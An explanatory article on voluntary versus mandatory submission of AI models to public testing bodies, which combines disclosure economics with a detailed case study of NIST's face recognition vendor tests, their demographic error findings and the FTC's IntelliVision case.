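# Voluntary versus Mandatory Submission of AI Models to Public Testing Bodies

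## What submitting a model for testing means, and who can be expected to do it

A public testing body is an organisation, usually part of government, that measures how products perform and reports the results to officials, buyers or the public. Several such bodies now test AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory standards and measurement agency, tests face recognition software. A newer part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work.

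Submission means giving an outside body a model or product, or working access to it, for testing. A developer may send the complete program, or it may give more limited access by keeping the model on its own computers and letting testers send it questions over a connection. In most countries, the developer also decides whether to submit at all. Published results therefore describe the models that someone chose to submit, which may or may not resemble the others. A selection effect is a difference between the tested products and all products that arises from who submitted or what they submitted.

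A law can require developers to submit their models. This removes one source of selection but tends to create other problems, since a firm that has to take a test still has some say over how it prepares, when it submits the model and how much the test covers.

Economists developed most of the theory in this section decades ago to explain markets for apples, used cars and company shares. It applies only partly to AI, and the cases where it doesn't apply are often the informative ones.

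### Four decisions

The statement that a government has "tested" a model doesn't specify how several separate decisions were made. The first is whether to run a test at all. AI developers test their own models constantly, and a firm that runs a test in-house and files the result away has made only this decision. The second is whether to submit the model to testers whom the developer does not employ. The third is who sees the findings. The testing body may send them to the developer alone, share them within government or publish them, and that choice may be made by the developer or the body, or set by statute. The fourth is whether a bad result blocks release.

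Any of these decisions can be voluntary while the others are compulsory. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics of the subject, mentions American fuel-economy rules, which require carmakers to measure the fuel economy of their own cars and report the figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. The testing and reporting are compulsory, but the manufacturer does the testing. Licensing controls the decision about release, since a practitioner without a licence may not practise. Disclosure doesn't directly restrict who may sell, and relies on customers to avoid poor products.

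Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its release to the public, whether or not the tester has the power to stop that release. A government body can examine a model a week before launch, find something alarming and have no authority to do more than tell the developer. Another body might be able to block a release but never publish its findings, so the public would learn only that each released model had passed.

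Developers update their products, so under any of these arrangements a test result may not describe the version in use. The gap between the tested version and the one in use is called version drift.

### From invitation to legal duty

In a voluntary regime, a developer may decline to submit a model without breaking any law, though declining may still annoy customers or officials. Dranove and Jin trace one such regime back to 1894, when American fire underwriters set up an Electrical Bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories. The bureau tested the safety of fittings and electrical devices for a fee, so makers of good fittings could pay to set themselves apart from makers of bad ones.

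A conditional requirement binds only those who want something in return, such as a government contract or a label. Hospital accreditation in the United States has worked this way. An industry body accredits hospitals, and many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without accreditation. This kind of pressure can be severe even without a law. Its strength depends on how much of the seller's income comes from the buyer who sets the condition, so a developer with plenty of other customers can turn down the contract.

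In a mandatory regime, the law requires firms to submit their products for testing or lets an authority demand them. If every firm must submit, the tested products are in principle the whole market. If the authority can choose whether to demand a product, only the products it demands are tested, and if officials never use that power, the published record looks much as it would under a voluntary regime. A mandatory regime can also let firms choose who tests their products. Dranove and Jin describe an American rule, in force at the time of their survey, that required every public bond to have a rating from a certified agency. The issuer chose the agency and paid its fee, so it was free to look for a lenient one.

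Testing without consent falls outside this range because the tester buys the product or downloads the model and needs nothing from the maker. The magazine now known as *Consumer Reports* began in May 1936 with evaluations of milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings, and it did not need the manufacturers' consent. The method suits AI models whose developers publish the files for anyone to download. If a model stays on its developer's computers, a tester can pay for access like any other customer, but then sees only what customers see, and only after release. Pre-deployment testing always needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

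### Why every seller might come forward

According to two papers from 1981, nearly all makers will voluntarily submit their products for testing under certain conditions, even if the products are mediocre or poor. This is surprising because one would expect makers to submit only good products, so that the tested products would look better than the market as a whole.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the point with a seller of apples. The apples come in closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100. The seller knows the number in each box and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible customer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the customer concludes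 that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Since customers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, the seller does best to state the true number.

The same argument works for a quality score. Suppose products are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody discloses, every product sells for the average, 50. A seller whose product is worth 70 can do better by proving it, and so can everyone else above 50. Once they do, the undisclosed products are worth between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Now everyone above 25 wants to disclose, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on until every seller but the worst has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens because buyers take nondisclosure as a sign of low quality.

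In general, if buyers pay a price *P* for products whose sellers stay silent, every seller with quality above *P* discloses, so every silent seller's product has quality *P* or less. Buyers pay the average quality of these products, so that average must equal *P*, which is possible only if they all have quality exactly *P*. When quality is spread over a range, no sizeable group of silent sellers can meet this condition.

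Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. At equilibrium, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to withhold nothing that matters.

The argument is more relevant to frontier AI than its fruit-stall setting suggests, because it doesn't depend on sellers having many competitors or a reputation to protect. Grossman was mainly interested in a monopolist selling to customers who had never dealt with the firm and never would again, because buyers know least about new products and new products often have only one maker. He also distinguished a law against lying from a law that requires disclosure. If sellers cannot lie and can prove what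 they say at no cost, requiring disclosure adds nothing to the ban on lying. On this view, compulsory testing would be an expensive way of getting what the market already provides.

The argument also shows that a testing body is useful because it makes developers' claims checkable. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no agreed meaning. A developer's assurance that its model is safe is like the doctor's boast, while a score on a defined test run by someone else is closer to the diamond's weight. Without such a measure, the seller of a good model cannot prove that it is good, so unravelling cannot begin.

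Dranove and Jin list many assumptions behind the result. Quality must lie along a single scale, sellers must know their own quality, and disclosure must cost nothing. Buyers must know what range of quality exists, draw the right conclusion from silence, and be willing to pay something for any improvement. That last assumption is doubtful for some of the tests that matter most in AI, though it seems harmless for goods like apples. If a test measures whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, the ordinary customer gains little from a good score, because the danger falls on other people. That customer won't value a model much less when its developer stays silent, so the developer has little reason to disclose the score.

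Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. If the maker of a less harmful brand had published it, the company would have gained on its rivals but also lost customers who quit smoking.

Selection can affect which results are reported as well as which firms submit. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many pieces of evidence but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a product has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a typical result is 50, but the best three will average about 82. Milgrom's buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that every unreported result is no better than the worst one he has seen. A reader who takes the three scores as a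 fair sample will greatly overestimate the product's typical result, even though each score is accurate.

### What a modest cost does

Submission is never free. Somebody must prepare the product, answer the testers' questions and perhaps pay a fee. An AI developer may also fear delay, or the leak of a trade secret. Two economists, Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983, added such a cost to the theory and found that unravelling then stops partway. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the condition in compact form. Let *c* be the cost of disclosure and *T* the quality of the seller who is just indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet. Then

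*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

The left side is what this seller keeps after paying to prove the product's quality. The right side is the average quality of all products at or below *T*, which is what buyers pay for a product whose seller has not proved its quality.

If qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, the average quality below *T* is *T*/2, so the condition becomes *T* − 10 = *T*/2, and *T* is 20. A seller whose product has a quality of exactly 20 nets 10 either way, because he can disclose, sell for 20 and pay the 10, or not disclose and sell for 10. A seller at 15 would net only 5 by disclosing, so he does better by not disclosing and selling for 10, as does every other seller below 20. Sellers above 20 disclose. Their products make up four-fifths of the total and have an average quality of 60.

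The threshold for disclosure is twice the cost. Half of it is the direct effect of the fee. The other half arises because each seller who drops out raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence slightly more attractive to the next seller. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses. An expensive or slow test can therefore leave a voluntary scheme with no participants, even when every buyer is as sceptical as the theory assumes.

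All this assumes that buyers draw the correct inference when a seller stays silent. Suppose they instead value every undisclosed product at 50, the average of all products. A seller then compares 50 with his own quality minus 10, and discloses only if his quality is above 60. The share of sellers who stay silent grows from a fifth to three-fifths. Tested products average 80 and undisclosed ones 30, so buyers overpay for undisclosed products by 20 on average.

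In the case between these extremes, some buyers are sceptical and others are not. If the price reflects the average of what buyers would pay, and one buyer in four assumes 50 while the rest reason correctly, the threshold is 36.

| How buyers value a silent product | Silent below | Share tested | Average of tested products | Average of silent products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at its true average | 20 | 80% | 60 | 10 |
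| One in four at 50, the rest at its true average | 36 | 64% | 68 | 18 |
| All at 50 | 60 | 40% | 80 | 30 |

The average of all products is 50 in every row, but the average of the tested products rises as participation falls. High published scores may mean that the products are good or that most of the bad ones are missing. A reader can't tell which from the scores alone, without also knowing how many products exist and how many their makers submitted.

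More disclosure is not necessarily better. In the top row, four sellers in five each spend 10 on testing, an average of 8 per product across the market, but the average price is still 50, the same as if nobody had tested. Good sellers gain at the expense of bad ones, and sellers as a group lose what they spent on testing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, that government should if anything subsidise sale without disclosure, and that the model gave no support to mandatory disclosure. He warned that the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

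A larger reservation is that the calculation leaves out some effects of knowing a product's quality. The 8 per product is pure waste only if that knowledge changes nothing except the price. Dranove and Jin point out that it can also help buyers find products that suit them better, lead sellers to improve what they make, and drive the worst out of the market. The calculation also counts only sellers and buyers, so it misses the harm a dangerous product does to people who never bought it. Much government testing of AI exists to protect those people.

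### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether real buyers resemble the top row of the table or the bottom one. In a simple game, a sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had or had not revealed. The researchers also asked players in both roles what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless actions.

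Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Unravelling therefore failed because withholding information worked for senders, not because they were timid or confused.

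Many receivers in the experiment were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, and buyers differ a great deal in how much feedback they get. Someone who buys lunch every day quickly learns what an unlabelled sandwich is like. But a hospital or ministry that picks an AI model once every few years, and may never find out how a rival model would have done, learns very little about what a developer's silence meant. Buyers may get no feedback at all on rare and serious failures until one happens. The experiment was a laboratory game with abstract information, whereas a professional buyer can at least ask why a product has no test result. It still gives good reason to doubt that buyers will penalise developers who stay silent.

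In the table, the threshold for disclosure rises from 20 to 36 when only one buyer in four is trusting. Even if disclosure were free, sellers of products below 20 would stay silent with that share of trusting buyers, whereas all sellers would disclose if every buyer were sceptical.

### When the seller may have nothing to disclose

The cases so far assume that every seller knows the quality of his own product and that every buyer knows this. Milgrom was explicit that this is a strong assumption. His buyer can in effect verify both the facts a seller presents and the statement "I have reported everything I know." In AI, outsiders can rarely verify that a developer has reported everything it knows. A developer that says nothing about a particular danger may have tested for it and disliked the result, or may never have tested for it.

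If some sellers have no test result, that is enough to stop unravelling, even when disclosure is free and everyone reasons perfectly. Smith sets out the argument, which goes back to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Sellers without a result have nothing to disclose, and their products are of average quality. Sellers with bad results can stay silent too. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay a price based on the average quality of both, which is more than the bad products are worth.

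On the same scale of 0 to 100, the model shows that even a small share of sellers without results lets others hide bad ones. If one seller in ten has no result, informed sellers with scores below 24 stay silent. If half have none, the threshold rises to about 41. It never reaches 50, because the silent group always includes some sellers concealing bad results and is therefore worth less than the average. A voluntary regime therefore works better where outsiders know which tests a developer has run. A public list of completed tests, even one without scores, would make some bad results harder to hide.

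Requiring sellers to disclose whatever results they have may lead them to collect less information when it is costly to acquire. Dranove and Jin summarise this result from Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984) with the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to reveal all the findings.

Suppose a seller does not know the quality of his product until he tests it. The test costs 10, and publishing the result is free.

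Under a duty to disclose, a seller who tests must publish the result, whatever it is. On average he will get 50 for the product, less 10 for the test, which leaves 40. If a seller publishes nothing, buyers know he isn't hiding a bad result, because the law would have required him to publish it. They pay him 50, so no seller tests.

Without the duty to disclose, every seller tests. If buyers offered 50 for a product with no published result, a seller could test in private, publish any result above 50 and withhold the rest. Half the time he would have a product worth 75 on average, and half the time he would collect 50 for staying silent, so he would take in 62.5 on average and keep 52.5 after paying for the test. That is more than the 50 he would get without testing. But buyers can work out that everybody has tested and that a silent seller must be hiding something, so unravelling begins and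 all the results come out. The sellers end up with 40 each on average, which is less than they would get under the duty. Buyers learn every result, whereas under the duty they would learn nothing.

The example depends on fully sceptical buyers, which the laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt, and on a fairly cheap test. If the test costs 20 and buyers offer 50 to a seller who stays silent, testing privately is no longer worthwhile, and a second outcome becomes possible in which nobody tests even without the duty. The example also assumes that the authorities catch every seller who hides a result. A later article, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models the more realistic case in which an auditor or reporter detects concealment only some of the time and the seller then pays damages. When enforcement is patchy, a seller's silence under a legal duty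 no longer proves that the seller has no result to hide.

Still, a rule that requires AI developers to report dangerous capabilities they discover, but doesn't require them to look, gives them a reason to look less hard. One remedy is to require the test as well as the report. Another is to let an outside body run the test, so that the developer cannot choose ignorance. Neither fully solves the problem, because a compulsory test covers some qualities and omits others. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that when a product has several dimensions of quality, firms forced to disclose one of them may invest in that one and cut back on the rest.

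### Why a certifier may prefer to say less

A testing body that depends on volunteers can also influence who submits by choosing how much detail to publish. Many certifiers measure quality finely but report only "pass" or "certified". *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that this can leave the public better informed than publishing exact scores. When scores are exact, makers of middling products would rather stay silent than advertise a mediocre number. A coarse grade gives their products the same label as somewhat better ones, so more makers apply. Under the best coarse scheme, the public gains more information from the extra participation than it loses in detail. In some circumstances, the best scheme is plain pass-fail grading.

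In the running example, with exact scores, sceptical buyers and a cost of 10, makers of products below 20 stayed silent. Suppose the certifier instead gives every product from 10 to 22 the same basic pass and prints exact scores above that. Products with a basic pass are worth 16 on average, which leaves their makers 6 after the cost. That is more than they would get by staying silent, because the products without a result now range only from 0 to 10 and sell for 5. Makers therefore submit nine products in ten, up from eight. Buyers can no longer tell a 20 from a 22, but they can now tell a 5 from a 15.

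The certifier in this account is trying to inform the public, but pass-fail tests can also arise when sellers choose the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies such a market and finds that simple pass-fail certification is likely to dominate there too. It also finds that a social planner could improve the outcome and save on testing costs by raising the standard. The label "certified" can therefore come from a certifier that made its scores less detailed to attract reluctant firms, or from firms that chose a standard they expected to meet, and buyers can't tell which unless they know who set the pass mark.

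## Face recognition at NIST: a voluntary public test

NIST cannot require anyone to submit face recognition software, yet it has tested hundreds of algorithms and published the scores under their developers' names. An algorithm here is the part of a face recognition product that compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. The test is free and its scores can be checked, so conditions are fairly close to those under which economists expect nearly every seller to volunteer.

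The tests grew out of a government research programme called FERET. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a history of the series, lists later rounds in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. Since February 2017 developers have been able to submit one-to-one algorithms, which compare two photographs, whenever they are ready. In autumn 2019 NIST also began continuously updating its results for one-to-many algorithms, which search a database for a face. It has since split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as judging picture quality and estimating age. The submission procedure stayed the same.

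### From compiled file to published score

The developer signs a participation agreement and packages its algorithm as a compiled library, a file that NIST's computers can run but that hides how the algorithm works. The library must respond to a fixed set of commands, called an interface, that NIST specifies. NIST charges nothing, but making the algorithm work with the interface takes some engineering time.

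*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the next steps. NIST first validates the software by running it on sample images and checking that the outputs are identical to the developer's. This shows only that the software runs at NIST as it did for the developer. NIST then times the software and, if it is fast enough, runs the full evaluation on photographs that the developer never sees, then generates and publishes a report. Software that is too slow gets no score, though NIST reserves the right to announce that the test could not be completed.

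The software must not learn from the test images or contact a server. If NIST detects that the software has tried to connect, NIST will stop all of the submitting organisation's tests and delete that organisation's reports.

Developers who take part give NIST permission to publish the findings. Once a company submits, it therefore cannot count on keeping a bad score private, although such a score does not block sales.

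Each developer may send NIST one algorithm every four calendar months. *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a NIST page last updated in April 2025, still gives that limit for the main tracks. Grother and colleagues explained that the limit saves computing time and slows down developers who would otherwise tune their software to the test. A developer can learn from a score alone whether the latest change helped, so a company that could submit every day would gradually fit its algorithm to NIST's photographs. Three attempts a year leave much less room for that, or for picking the best of many variants, as some AI leaderboards have allowed. New photographs also make it harder to tune software to the test. NIST closed its face tests in the summer of 2025 to replace computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*,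 a trade news article.

A poor score can still become hard to find. NIST's policy is to list only two algorithms per developer in its main results, and NIST (2020) dropped older results from five developers in one edition of the one-to-one report. The one-to-many leaderboard opens on a tab showing each developer's most accurate algorithm, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The rest are listed under other tabs, which a reader may not open.

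### Two kinds of error

An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and pairs that score at or above it count as matches. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that count as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold.

Iris ID first entered the one-to-one test in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that its false non-match rate on border photographs was 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. At those rates, the algorithm would wrongly reject 108 of 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and wrongly accept ten of 10 million pairs of photographs of different people. Lowering the threshold, the score required for a match, would reduce wrongful rejections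 but increase wrongful acceptances. Because of this trade-off, and because developers use different scoring scales, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate and then compares the false non-match rates.

Searching a database is harder than checking one claimed identity. If an algorithm ran a search as 12 million separate comparisons, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 12 false matches per search. NIST therefore measures one-to-many algorithms separately. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone.

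### Who takes part

In 2010 NIST tested algorithms from seven companies and three universities, including most of the known providers. It received submissions from 16 organisations for its 2013 test. The 2018 one-to-many report covered 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university, although its summary gives the number of developers as 45. In 2019 the total was 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. By February 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In March 2026 the one-to-one test alone had more than 350.

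These totals count algorithms, and a developer may have several. Some of the growth also comes from new companies entering the market, so it does not prove that a larger share of the industry now submits. Universities' share of entrants fell from three in ten in 2010 to one in 40 in 2018.

Competition near the top is close. Iris ID ranked only 112th on border photographs with an error rate of about one in 93. The leaders at the time included QazSmartVision, Paravision and Innovatrics. In August 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between vendors were narrowing. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories rose high in the one-to-many rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). The trade press described this American developer as a mystery,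 and it is the kind of unknown seller Grossman had in mind.

NIST also restricts who can enter the one-to-many test. It already required developers to show high accuracy in the one-to-one test first (NIST, 2019), and in October 2026 it set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for newcomers (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The one-to-many results therefore exclude weak newcomers by design, and the stricter entry rule may partly explain any improvement in average accuracy.

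### The 2018 identification report

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested how well algorithms could find a face in a large database. Their main collection held 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. They also used webcam pictures, press and amateur photographs, and faces cropped from surveillance video. Developers sent prototypes in February and June 2018 and received technical feedback after each round.

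To measure progress, the researchers exactly repeated a test from 2013, with the same database of 1.6 million people.

| Kind of error | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct person not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Correct person not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Correct person missed when the threshold allows false positives in one search per 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

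The first row shows a roughly twentyfold improvement and the last shows about a sixfold one. At least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from 2013.

With 12 million people in the database, a Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the correct person first in only 0.45% of searches. At the strict threshold in the last row of the table, it missed 15.8%, while an algorithm from another entrant, SIAT, missed 10.7%. Which algorithm is most accurate therefore depends on how it will be used. A detective with time to look through a list of candidates cares about the ranking. An agency that checks thousands of licence applications a day lacks the staff to review every search, so it has to rely on a threshold.

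Error rates in a given test ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, and the researchers wrote that some algorithms "should not be deployed". The developers of those algorithms had submitted them voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with a simple picture in which only good sellers submit. Some may not have known how their algorithms compared with others until NIST tested them. The feedback was also valuable whatever a company's rank, and some developers cut their misses by as much as a factor of five between February and June.

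### The 2019 demographic report

A year later, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had records of race. For the others, the report used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

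NIST kept each algorithm's threshold the same for every group, because most real systems have one fixed threshold. Many academic studies instead compared groups at equal false positive rates, which hides any difference in those rates.

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China instead had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect these rates. In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly.

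With a hundredfold difference, a threshold that produces one false match per 100,000 comparisons in the group with the lowest rate would produce one per 1,000 in the group with the highest. The higher rate makes it easier for an impostor to get through a door locked by face recognition. In a police search, it can make an innocent person a suspect.

A few one-to-many algorithms, including one from Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues chose not to average results across algorithms, because an organisation normally uses only one and needs to know how it performs.

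Since 2017 NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms data on demographic differences, hoping they would reduce those differences. In its 2019 report, NIST conceded that a main incentive for participants was still to lower false negatives overall, and said it planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across demographic groups.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives the ratio between the worst and best groups' false match rates for each one-to-one algorithm. NIST also compares the worst group's rate with the geometric mean, a kind of average, across all groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, this second measure ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches in 2022, but was nearly always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches.

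NIST has since added a demographic table for one-to-many algorithms. Its December 2025 slides include an algorithm whose false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. NIST cautions that such figures depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database. The database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which can explain only a small part of the gap. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the differences also remained in the one-to-one test.

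### Who stayed out or came late

Grother and colleagues estimated that the 2018 entrants made up a substantial majority of the face recognition industry. They added that some companies claiming to do face recognition, and most academic institutions active in the field, had not taken part.

Amazon was the best-known company missing from the 2019 report. It was selling a cloud service called Rekognition to police forces, and said that NIST's test did not suit a cloud service. NIST's rules do make submission harder for cloud services, because the software has to run on NIST's own computers without contacting a server. But Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud, and it submitted an algorithm that ranked first on several measures in 2018. Adapting the software looks like engineering work that a company of Amazon's size could have done. Without a score, outsiders could not tell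 whether Amazon's algorithm was weak or just hard to submit in the required format.

Clearview AI, which searches a database of photographs collected from the internet, first submitted an algorithm to NIST in autumn 2021, when police forces were already using its product. A NIST score measures how the algorithm performs on NIST's photographs, and the 2019 demographic analysis used no images from the internet. Even an excellent result would therefore not show how often a search of Clearview's own database points to the wrong person.

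### Prototypes and products

Companies submit prototypes, and Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that these were not necessarily available as finished products, so a customer may be unable to buy the algorithm that earned the ranking. The tested version can also be newer than the one in use. Accuracy improved between 2013 and 2018, so an agency still using software from 2013 could be making many more errors than its supplier's latest score implied. The 2018 report advised buyers to find out whether their installed algorithms predated the prototypes and to ask suppliers for the latest versions.

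A working system also includes a camera, a threshold chosen by the operator and, often, a person who reviews the candidates, none of which NIST tests. NIST's own slides illustrate the risk with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said the chain's surveillance system produced thousands of false positive matches. Grother and colleagues recommended that owners measure the accuracy of the algorithm they use on their own images. A public ranking can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it cannot replace that check.

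### How the industry and its critics read the 2019 results

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the technology worked "far more effectively across racial and other demographic groups" than had been widely reported. Privacy SOS, a website of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, emphasised that most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black women than for white men. It called these results a best case because NIST had used standardised photographs in a controlled setting.

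Much of this disagreement is about whether to look at absolute or relative error. If the false match rate is one in 10 million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, the second rate is a hundred times higher, but both are small. Neither is very alarming for someone unlocking a phone. But a government that runs millions of comparisons will get false matches, and they will fall mostly on the second group.

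Poor photographs cause more false non-matches, and on the lower-quality border images these errors were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. But the large differences in false positives appeared in high-quality photographs, so better cameras would not remove them.

The test included only algorithms that developers had submitted, which complicates both readings of the results as evidence about face recognition in general. Some of those algorithms were not on sale, and Amazon's, which police were using, was not among them. NIST was more careful in its own summary, saying that accuracy across groups depended on the algorithm, the application and the data.

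### The IntelliVision case

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision Technologies of making false or unsupported claims about its face recognition software, which its parent company had built into home security products. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market.

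IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC pointed out that the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. As of 19 December 2023, none of the company's algorithms ranked in the top 100 for false non-match rate. That is hard to reconcile with a claim to be among the most accurate, although an algorithm outside the top 100 can still be useful, given how many developers enter.

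The FTC also alleged, in claims unrelated to NIST, that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, though it advertised millions of faces, and that it lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). It forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software or how well it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, as the FTC explained when it proposed the terms.

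The FTC could compare IntelliVision's claims about bias with the scores, but the scores had not stopped the company from advertising those claims. It made them from late 2018 until early 2024, and its results were public for much of that time. Its customers included equipment manufacturers and large integrators, which would be expected to check. The claims lasted for years anyway, which suggests that even professional buyers do not always consult a free public record.

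The case also shows a disadvantage of volunteering. The FTC could compare IntelliVision's claims with NIST's results only because the company had submitted its algorithms. If a competitor had made the same claims without submitting its algorithms, the FTC could still have accused it of lacking evidence, as it did IntelliVision, but would have had more trouble showing that the claims were false.

### Did the ranking make the algorithms better?

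*Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives the longest series of error rates. With the threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the only algorithm in the first test, in 1993, wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 genuine pairs. The figure fell to 54 by 1997, and the average in 2002 was 20. The test images changed over the years, so these numbers show the direction of progress better than its speed.

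Companies care about their rank. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its "top performance" in a press release that August, and other vendors make similar announcements when results come out. In the 2018 report, Grother and colleagues credited NIST's evaluations with helping to improve the state of the art.

The timing suggests that ranking was not the main cause of the improvement. NIST published results for both 2010 and 2013, and between those tests the leading company, NEC, reduced its misses by a little under 30%, while the other active developers managed around 10%. NIST ranked vendors throughout, but the twentyfold improvement came in the five years after 2013, when developers replaced their old methods with deep convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of images which features distinguish one face from another. Grother and colleagues attributed the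 gains to that replacement. Most of the research behind it aimed at recognising faces in press and social media photographs, and researchers measured their progress on other public benchmarks, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild.

Ranking may still have helped the new methods spread. A company that kept using an older approach could see in a public table how far it had fallen behind, and so could its customers. That would help explain why at least 28 developers had overtaken the 2013 leader by 2018. But competition for customers might have had the same effect, and there is no similar industry without a public ranking to compare with.

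NIST did more than rank algorithms. According to Jackson, it released large amounts of data to make it easier for new developers to enter the field. In 2005 it challenged companies and universities to improve performance tenfold. In 2017 it ran a contest in which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid cash prizes for the most accurate algorithms. The feedback it gave developers in 2018 could have improved their software even if NIST had never published a score.

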